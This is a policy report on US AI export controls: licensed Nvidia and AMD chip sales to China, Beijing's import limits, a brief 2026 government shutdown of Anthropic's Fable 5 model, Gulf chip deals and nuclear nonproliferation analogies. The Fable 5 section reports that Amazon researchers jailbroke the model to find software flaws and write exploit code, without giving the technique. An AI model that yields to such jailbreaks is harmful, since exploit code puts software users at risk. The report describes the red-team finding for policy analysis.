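Members of Congress objected almost at once. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call (2026). Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, had warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post's claim that it "handicaps" the president's ability to position the country against China. The bill would have let companies ship the H20 to most Chinese buyers without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware, so the dispute was mainly about the stronger chips.

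### What Commerce approved

On 19 November 2026, Mast's committee published confidential licensing records for the period from December 2025 to May 2026. News organisations reported different totals because they were counting different things.

Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, or about one in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), reports that almost 580,000 of these were Nvidia's, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

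Bloomberg reported a figure of 272,000 the same day, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026). This equals the sum of the approvals for four companies: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so the lower figure almost certainly counts only them.

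These totals cover approvals, and as of 11 May the records described the chips as "approved, not shipped". Chris McGuire, a former US official, said it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. That share is correct for approvals, but the records do not show that those companies had received any chips by 11 May. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon listed some of them only after BIS had approved their licences.

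The approvals covered a large number of chips by China's standards. If the Nvidia chips were all H200s and the AMD chips all MI325Xs, together they had the TPP of about 980,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that the approvals were "not that many", which is fair as a comment on Nvidia's business.

Accounts differ on how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Mast said that Nvidia's applications named two companies he suspected of being fronts for smugglers, though he did not say that BIS had approved sales to them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressed staff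 to approve sales faster. Commerce replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements, and BIS said that several agencies took part in each decision. BIS refused or left pending applications for about three-quarters of the chips that companies wanted to ship.

### What Beijing let in

Sales to Chinese buyers required both an American licence and import permission from the Chinese government, which for months allowed hardly any imports.

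In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described July deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers now had licences.

Chinese officials meanwhile told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a July report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for running finished models.

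This division suited Beijing because the H200 would help with training, where Huawei was weakest, and Chinese suppliers would still keep most of the lasting demand for chips to run models.

ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. James reported that the United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. By early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, enough for a serious training run but a small part of what BIS had approved.

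Most of the remaining chips were apparently in Hong Kong. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were there, waiting for Chinese approval to enter the mainland. That number is hard to check. It is slightly higher than the number approved for Nvidia up to May, although BIS may have approved more after that. Nvidia also reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Both figures can be right if Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold.

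Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. Nvidia also left them out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

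Several explanations are plausible. Beijing was still blocking large imports, so Nvidia had little to gain by sending more chips to a warehouse. The politics in Washington had also turned against the sales. BIS had announced its rule on remote access the day before, although it did not withdraw permission to sell H200s to China.

Nvidia created a board committee on the day of the announcement to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chairman, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". That suggests American politics played a part, but it does not show whether Nvidia would have kept shipping if China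 had been willing to accept the chips.

Nvidia continued to do business with Chinese customers despite the halt. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of its revenue that quarter. If the $2.4 billion of licensed chips had made up that entire share, Nvidia's total revenue would have been only about $25 billion, less than its quarterly revenue two years earlier. Most of the revenue from these customers must therefore have come from other products.

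### Did dependence form?

Critics of the sales argue that Beijing accepted a limited number of American chips where its own were weakest, and kept them out of the market it wanted for Huawei. In their view, the sales gave China some help with training its models but did not create the Chinese dependence that was supposed to justify that help.

The sales probably took few orders from Huawei, which could already sell every AI chip it made. This weakens the case for the sales, even if Beijing would eventually have let in more US chips.

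Defenders reply that the trial came too late and was too short. Washington had restricted Nvidia's best chips since 2022. It then banned the H20, allowed it again within about three months, and, by Nvidia's account, took more than half a year over the H200 licences. Defenders argue that no sensible government would have let its companies rely on American supply after that. They add that lock-in takes years, and only about three months passed between the first deliveries under Chinese import licences and Nvidia's halt, which is too short to show much. Huang still argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

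The point about trust is a good one, and events have strengthened it. Anyone in Beijing who warned in January that the supply might stop was right by November. But this is a better argument against the 2022 controls than for the 2026 sales, because the United States cannot restore trust with a licence that the next president or Congress could revoke. A promise lasting many years might restore it, but few people in Washington would agree to one, and Beijing would have little reason to believe it. Beijing was also trying to develop its own chips before the first ban, so it might have limited purchases from Nvidia anyway.

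The trial's short length is a weaker excuse, because more time would have helped only if Beijing had changed its policy. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 within weeks of the American reversal, and it restricted the H200 before most buyers had received any.

The evidence supports the critics on the main question, although Chinese companies behaved much as Sacks and Huang had predicted. They wanted Nvidia's chips, and some paid three times the earlier price. The theory that sales would create dependence failed because it relied on these companies being free to choose, and Beijing did not let them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether selling to partner countries creates dependence, since many of those governments have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

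It is less clear how the few chips that did get through will affect Chinese developers' reliance on Nvidia. A developer that trains models on an H200 keeps using CUDA for its most difficult work, which helps Nvidia. But if it has to run those models on Huawei's chips, its engineers learn to move software between the two systems, which makes switching suppliers easier. A partial supply could therefore leave China less dependent on Nvidia than either critics or defenders expect.

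The critics can also overstate the harm. The quarter's licensed sales, about 80,000 chips, provided roughly an eighth as much computing power as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. But the harm was limited mostly because Beijing refused chips that BIS had approved. If China had let in everything BIS approved, the sales would have been the largest known addition to its computing power since the controls began, larger than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling.

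A weaker Nvidia product may provide the next test of Sacks's idea of competing with a less capable chip. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, according to Reuters. The orders were worth more than $35 billion at list price, almost 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October. The cards comply with the American rules, so the remaining obstacle may again be Beijing, which told companies in September 2025 to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. If Beijing allows the RTX Pro 5500 in and Chinese companies use it to run their models, that will be much better evidence for Sacks's idea than the H200 provided.

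## Will partner countries rely on American AI?

Beijing could keep most of Nvidia's chips out of China because it had Huawei to fall back on. Few US partner countries have a similar alternative, so they are a better test of whether selling American AI makes buyers depend on it. But they have reason to be cautious too, because Washington might cut them off.

That possibility also gives Washington leverage. American companies can earn money from foreign customers without anyone threatening to stop the sales, but to change what a foreign government does, such as getting it to remove Huawei's equipment, Washington needs something it can withhold. Woodward and Rogoyski take this idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who found that a state at the hub of a network can shut others out or watch what they do. The same power worries customers, and a careful buyer will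 pay more to be able to do without a service if it is easier to withdraw.

Washington could promise its allies uninterrupted access, but it would lose much of its leverage over them if they believed the promise. They have little reason to believe it, since a later administration could break it. Until June 2026 this problem was mostly theoretical.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its scheme for using AI to find and fix security flaws. According to Fortune (2026), institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Mythos through the scheme.

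On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign person use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government has not published the letter, which gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most of what is known about the reasons comes from the two sides' later accounts. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

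David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claim that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Tech Policy Press also mentions a report, from a single source, that officials may have acted because they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities.

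Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that every model it later tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, anything the order kept from foreign attackers was also available from a Chinese company.

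The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June it let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, all of them American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The permission also covered foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June the government lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

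In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, linked lifting the restrictions to such commitments.

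### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without a new regulation or public comment. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of particular chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported capabilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about such users. But it calls a licence requirement for every foreign person,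 whatever their country or purpose, "without precedent".

The letter also relied on two doubtful readings of the law. The first is that the model itself is controlled "technology". The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not say what that item was. The second is that using a model over a network counts as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Members of Congress were trying to pass the Remote Access Security Act because they thought BIS lacked the power to control remote use.

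BIS avoided the second problem in its November rule on rented chips by controlling the shipment of the chips instead of the customer's use of them, but in June there was no shipment to control. Rozenshtein still considers the legal authority plausible on its face. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the order, but that did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose it.

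### When denial moves from chips to models

The Diffusion Rule protected the weights of the best American models but let most foreign customers use those models over a network. With its June order, Commerce reversed that arrangement by restricting use of the models while the weights stayed where they were.

A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. As Rozenshtein points out, it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

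Denying access to a model also works much faster than denying chips. If Washington refuses a country more chips, its existing chips keep running for years, and it has time to find other suppliers. A customer that uses a model over a network can lose it within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built the two models into their daily work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers that bought access through large cloud companies lost it too, because the order bound Anthropic itself.

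Nationality is also a poor way to decide who may use a model. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not. Screening users by what they were trying to do would have fitted the stated danger better, and the new classifier does roughly that.

This supports a more charitable reading of the episode. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sees it as a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. On this view, officials wanted to stop a risky model and singled out foreigners because export control was the only power they could use immediately. The models were unavailable in the United States too, which fits this reading. IAPP is probably right about the motive, but that is less reassuring to foreign customers, who lose the service either way and now know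 that the quickest legal tool applies to foreigners.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the US government can withdraw a model at any time, without notice and usually without compensation, and that it did so without published criteria and, at first, without exceptions for allies. They expect it to withdraw models again because governments tend to reuse a tool that has worked. They cite reports that other leading developers now let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer that, at the government's request, released new models to a small group of partners first, in late June.

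The end of the order did not fully restore allies to their earlier position. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when Glasswing's foreign members could use Mythos 5. On 5 July, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which NATO allies could use such models.

### What allied governments did

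The order came three days before the G7 summit in France. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their service was switched on and off, and he promised more money for French AI as insurance. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also led talks on getting the best models to allies through trusted partners.

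Other Europeans spoke of independence. The EU's commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called the shutdown "another wake-up call". The French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, saw it in *Dependence Day?* (2026) as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) was still describing the shutdown's effect on Europe's desire for its own AI.

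Cameron Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the government cannot export the full American stack while refusing its best models to every foreigner. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance began in 2013, compares the damage to that caused by the leaks. After them, European leaders called for their own data centres and networks, and the EU's highest court twice struck down agreements on sending data to the United States.

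The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 percent of the European cloud market more than a decade after Snowden's disclosures. Europeans distrusted American technology but kept buying it because the alternatives were worse or more expensive.

Woodward and Rogoyski prefer GPS as a precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own satellite navigation systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They think the problem is worse for AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. But Europeans kept using GPS after they built Galileo, and their phones use both systems.

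An example shows why a customer might do the same with AI. Suppose a Spanish bank gains $50 million a year from using the best American model instead of the best model it could run itself. An 18-day shutdown with no substitute would cost it $10 million a day, or $180 million in total. If the bank expects one such shutdown every ten years, the average cost is $18 million a year. That is less than the gain, so the bank should keep the American model, but it can sensibly spend up to $18 million a year on a substitute that would prevent the loss. Without a substitute, it would do better to switch to a model it runs itself only if it expected such shutdowns more often than about every three and a half years.

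One shutdown is therefore more likely to make customers buy insurance than to drive them away. Repeated shutdowns could do the second.

### Chips for the Gulf

Washington has treated partners that want chips differently from those that wanted Fable 5. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce announced it was withdrawing the Diffusion Rule, President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia to begin a regional tour. Within days, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

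The approvals came more slowly. In November 2025, Commerce cleared 35,000 Blackwell-equivalent chips for G42, at most about a third of its share for one year under the reported plan. (Fudan University's account could also mean 35,000 for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain together.) But even if each chip were only as fast as a B200, 35,000 would provide as much computing power as about 80,000 H100s, well above the Diffusion Rule's ordinary country cap of about 50,000.

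In return, the UAE agreed to limit its cooperation with China and to follow American security and compliance rules, which include removing Huawei equipment. It also pledged about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over ten years. That is more than twice the country's annual economic output, so the figure is best treated as an ambition until the money arrives. Humain plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centres with 2,200 megawatts of capacity, and Woodward and Rogoyski say it has also aligned itself with American technology rules.

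The UAE is the best evidence that the US can use chips to change other countries' policies. It gave up Chinese equipment it already had, and Washington has kept much of its leverage because the campus is far from full. The campus's five gigawatts could power roughly 3.5 million H100s, so filling it will take many more American licences, which Commerce can refuse if the UAE breaks its promises.

Gulf buyers are also safer than Anthropic's customers were. If relations break down, the chips in Abu Dhabi will keep working, at least until they wear out or become obsolete. That protection is weaker for chips in data centres run by American companies, because the US government could order those companies to stop serving local customers. Such chips make up most of the reported Emirati plan and two-thirds of the later agreement with Qatar.

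The Gulf is an unusual case, though, because its governments have cheap energy and plenty of money, and they strongly want American military protection. Their decisions do not show what Brazil or Indonesia would accept.

### The draft rule and Pax Silica

In early 2026 officials considered applying something like the Gulf bargain to the whole world. Bloomberg reported the draft on 5 March. Fudan University describes three levels, which depended on the size of the purchase instead of the buyer's country:

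| Size of purchase, in Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent | What the draft reportedly required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | A simpler process, probably a licence exception with conditions |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Approval from the US government before applying for a licence |
| More than 200,000 for one company | Security assurances from the host government, and "matching investment" in American AI |

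The draft would have removed one cause of offence in the Diffusion Rule, since Poland and Spain would have faced the same thresholds. But it would have done so by extending the licence requirement to the closest allies, which the earlier rule had mostly exempted. Fudan University expected that buyers at the middle level would have to disclose a data centre's purpose and who would rent its chips. American officials might also have inspected sites abroad.

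The demand for investment was the more important change. Security assurances reduce the risk of a sale, but investment in the United States does not make a chip in Paris harder to smuggle or misuse. Allies would therefore have had reason to see the controls as partly a way to raise money. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, accepted that the draft could help prevent diversion but objected that its worldwide reach suggested the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than security.

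One White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's views on exporting the American stack, and another called it a very early set of ideas. On 13 March, eight days after the draft became public, the White House budget office's website showed that the government had withdrawn it. The administration dropped its attempt to make the exchange a general rule, but the UAE had already agreed to a similar one, so the idea survives in individual deals.

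Washington has also tried a gentler approach through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to build secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished servers, among friendly countries. Kerry counts 24 governments that support its declaration, which includes "efforts to partner on strategic stacks". In August 2026 the department offered up to $50 million for a system to certify the origin of chips, minerals and related goods so that they clear customs faster, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The system will begin with a pilot in Panama's ports.

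A certificate of origin could help honest buyers and make smuggling a little harder. But $50 million would buy fewer than 2,000 H200s, and faster customs clearance would not reassure a government that fears losing its licences or models. Pax Silica is of some use as a forum where partners can ask for firmer guarantees, but the project itself does not provide any.

### Where else could partners go?

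A partner country that wants to depend less on Washington can look for other chips or models, or develop its own AI programme, and each option protects it from a different risk.

| Option | Who could cut it off | What the country would still need |
|---|---|---|
| American model used over a network | The company or the US government, within hours | Everything, from the same suppliers |
| American chips in the country's own data centre | The US government, by refusing later orders | Replacements every few years |
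| Chinese open-weight model | Nobody, once the country has the weights; China could withhold the next version | Chips, usually American |
| Huawei chips | Huawei or Beijing, by refusing later orders | Different software, and a supplier with chips to spare |
| National model | Nobody, once trained | Imported chips and scarce engineers |

Huawei is the alternative that supporters of stack export mention most, but it is currently the hardest to buy from because of its chip shortage and the American legal warning of May 2025. Announced deals also do not always lead to sales. That same month, a Malaysian deputy minister said her country would install 3,000 Ascend processors for a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

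Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese chips. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that Singapore's national AI programme is building on Qwen. It also reports that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Singapore's use of Qwen is clear evidence of adoption. Downloads show interest, but a developer can download a model many times and never use it. Huawei's marketing shows that it wants to sell DeepSeek's models, but not that customers have adopted them.

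Open-weight models are attractive because nobody can take back a file that a customer has stored on its own computers. Closed American models became less attractive in June because access to them can be withdrawn. Beijing also gets little leverage from Chinese open-weight models for this reason, although their developers gain users and influence over how others build their software.

The protection has limits. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, and in most countries those will be Nvidia's. Weights also fall behind newer models, and China may not release the next version. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to its most advanced models. Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models at about the same time. Woodward and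 Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and the computers to run them, instead of relying on a website or a hosting company.

### National AI programmes

Many governments would like to depend on neither country. Kerry counts about 46 that are putting public money into some 135 "sovereign AI" projects, which are meant to give a country control over the AI it uses. But the UAE and Japan account for more than two-thirds of all disclosed investment, according to a CNAS index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. About 70 percent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A ministry that replaces an American cloud service with a national data centre full of Nvidia chips still depends on American technology, but at a different layer of the stack.

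Training a competitive frontier model is beyond nearly all of these programmes. The cost of the final training run for such models has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. The EU hopes to build four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the 550,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2, and the EU would have to import the chips. Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much.

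Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most countries should give up on training frontier models and pay for the ability to run good ones. They estimate that computers for sensitive government work and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. A country with such a system would still have AI after another shutdown, though its AI would be worse for a while.

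That would be enough for much routine work, including many cyber defence tasks such as sorting through logs and deciding which software to patch first. It would be less adequate against an attacker with a frontier model. For this reason, the authors think even well-prepared countries will still want American models, and they describe Britain's remaining problem as mainly diplomatic.

Their advice resembles what the United States tells its own agencies. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president instructed the national security agencies to use AI from several suppliers and to keep control of the systems they depend on. An ally that does the same is being prudent, and Washington should not mistake this for a move towards China.

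### Threats and purchases

Have American limits pushed partners towards China? In June, Macron made a point of bringing China into the discussion. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2026) that this was an attempt "to play China off of the U.S." and gain leverage over the Trump administration. But Macron announced money for French AI and asked for access to American models.

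The UAE, by contrast, responded to a licence requirement by removing Chinese equipment. Singapore chose a Chinese model, but it did so before BIS began requiring licences for chips going there, so that rule cannot have been the reason. None of these cases shows a government buying Chinese AI chips instead after facing an American limit.

That counts against the most alarming predictions of backfill, but only weakly, because buyers have had no real alternative and US restrictions have put little pressure on them to find one. Huawei had few chips to sell abroad. The country caps in the Diffusion Rule never took effect, the June shutdown lasted 18 days, and the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries is only weeks old. If Huawei has chips to spare later in the decade, buyers whom BIS has kept waiting for a licence will be able to buy from Huawei instead.

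Partner countries can already download Chinese alternatives to American models for free. Another shutdown would therefore most likely lead to a mixed stack, in which a partner runs Chinese models on American chips. That would suit Nvidia, but it should not satisfy a government that wants the world to adopt American models and standards.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest guarantees that might prevent it: published criteria for restricting a model, consultation in advance, exceptions for allies, and export packages with enforceable promises of continued service. A 90-day notice period, for example, would give customers time to switch, while Washington could still use the threat in a long dispute. But if Sacks was right about the danger in June, a 90-day delay would have given an attacker time to do a great deal of damage. Any guarantee would need an exception for emergencies, and foreign buyers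 would then want to know who decides what counts as one.

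## Can nonproliferation work for a general-purpose technology?

The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 because officials thought it could serve as a weapon. Customers who were using it as a tool objected. Nuclear technology can also be both a weapon and a tool, and the effort to stop its spread has gone better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

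Five conditions have helped:

- A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make.
- Few countries can supply the equipment for making them, and those countries mostly agree on whom to refuse.
- Inspectors can tell a power programme from a weapons programme, though only by looking closely.
- Most governments let the inspectors in.
- Countries that give up the bomb can get peaceful nuclear technology in return.

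American military protection has helped too. West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb, but they had less reason to do so with American forces on their soil.

### Chips and uranium

Uranium is scarce, and the amount needed for a bomb is stable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, assumes that a country might make a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, and has used that figure for decades. The best AI chips are scarce too, but the number needed for any given ability keeps falling. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a small bomb shrank in the same way. Officials could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces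 of uranium.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. That claim is too strong for frontier AI, since Chinese buyers would not pay double for smuggled servers if they could do without them. It is much more accurate for abilities that only the leading models had two or three years ago.

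The case for chip nonproliferation is strongest on the number of suppliers, which Belfield found to be smaller than for nuclear goods. It is weaker on agreement among suppliers. The Soviet Union helped found the main group of nuclear exporters in the 1970s because, like the United States, it did not want more nuclear powers. China, by contrast, is the target of the chip controls and so has a strong incentive to become a supplier itself.

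The nonproliferation model fits chips least well when inspectors have to tell harmless uses from harmful ones. Most power reactors use fuel containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, but an inspector can measure the difference in a sample. No measurement of a chip shows whether its owner will use it for a vaccine or a cyberattack. Regulators therefore rely on the size of a training run, which is a much rougher guide than enrichment level.

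Inspection is harder to judge because nobody has tried it for AI on a large scale. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. A cluster of thousands of chips is easy to find because it needs a lot of power, cooling and network equipment. But the same cluster may serve shoppers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check a declaration, inspectors would want to know how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this they could also learn how a company organises its most valuable work and how fast the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

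Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk, since inspectors who visit a power station learn little about a country's armed forces. But governments have often failed to agree on how much access to give. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance.

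Better technology does not necessarily settle such disputes, because software that detects a hidden training run can also extract more secrets from the inspection data, which gives the inspected country a reason to hand over less. Daley proposes that engineers design systems that reveal whether a run broke the limit and almost nothing else. He calls this property "filterability" and says it is still conjecture that it would hold against a hostile state.

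### Was the Diffusion Rule a bargain?

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets out what countries get in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The nuclear powers also promise in the treaty to negotiate towards disarmament, although many other members think they have done far too little.

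The Diffusion Rule seemed to offer a similar bargain. BIS wanted it to bring about the "responsible diffusion" of AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, the rule sought to encourage AI development in friendly countries and give businesses around the world a reason to adopt American standards. In effect, the United States was offering the middle group of countries the peaceful uses of AI if they accepted security checks and did not develop frontier AI themselves.

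Most of the countries concerned had good reasons not to see the Diffusion Rule as a bargain like the one in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV of the treaty offered help with reactors and fuel that many countries could not have produced alone. Polish companies, by contrast, had needed no licence to buy US AI chips before the rule, so it offered Poland only part of the access it already had.

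A bargain also binds both sides. Washington wrote the rule without negotiating it, accepted no limit on its own AI, and announced the rule's withdrawal after four months. A middle-group country that had removed its Chinese equipment to qualify would have had no treaty to appeal to. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the result a "two-tiered world order". The nuclear treaty is also unequal, since it recognises five nuclear powers and bars other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, but governments negotiated it and nearly all decided the benefits outweighed the inequality.

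The rule was closer to what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a strategy of leverage, in which the United States uses AI exports to obtain concessions. Leverage can work, as it did with the UAE, but only while the buyer needs the next shipment. Belfield's proposed chip treaty comes closer to Article IV. He would pair it with an international agency that promotes research, shares the benefits of AI and checks that members follow the rules, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

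The nuclear bargain also had a different target, since the superpowers offered it to third countries that neither wanted to have the bomb. Compute denial is aimed chiefly at China, and the Diffusion Rule offered China nothing for abstaining. Earlier controls on Western exports are a better guide to what happens when governments restrict a civilian product to hold back a rival.

### Three earlier controls

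#### Computers

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries through CoCom, a committee in Paris that eventually had 17 members. It restricted computers above a certain performance level, among many other goods. The Soviet Union responded by copying IBM's machines, and by the 1980s it was years behind and short of computers. The controls made catching up harder, but they were only one cause of the lag. Soviet factories also struggled to mass-produce reliable electronics, and their managers had little reason to please customers.

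CoCom's members kept having to raise their limits because computers that had once been exceptional were appearing in ordinary offices. The United States kept raising its own limits after CoCom closed. From January 1996, it required a licence to sell computers rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second, the measure then in use, to military buyers in about 50 countries, including Russia and China. In January 2002, President Bush raised that threshold to 190,000 million, an increase equivalent to doubling about every 11 months.

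By then the measure itself no longer made much sense. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers to do the work of a controlled one.

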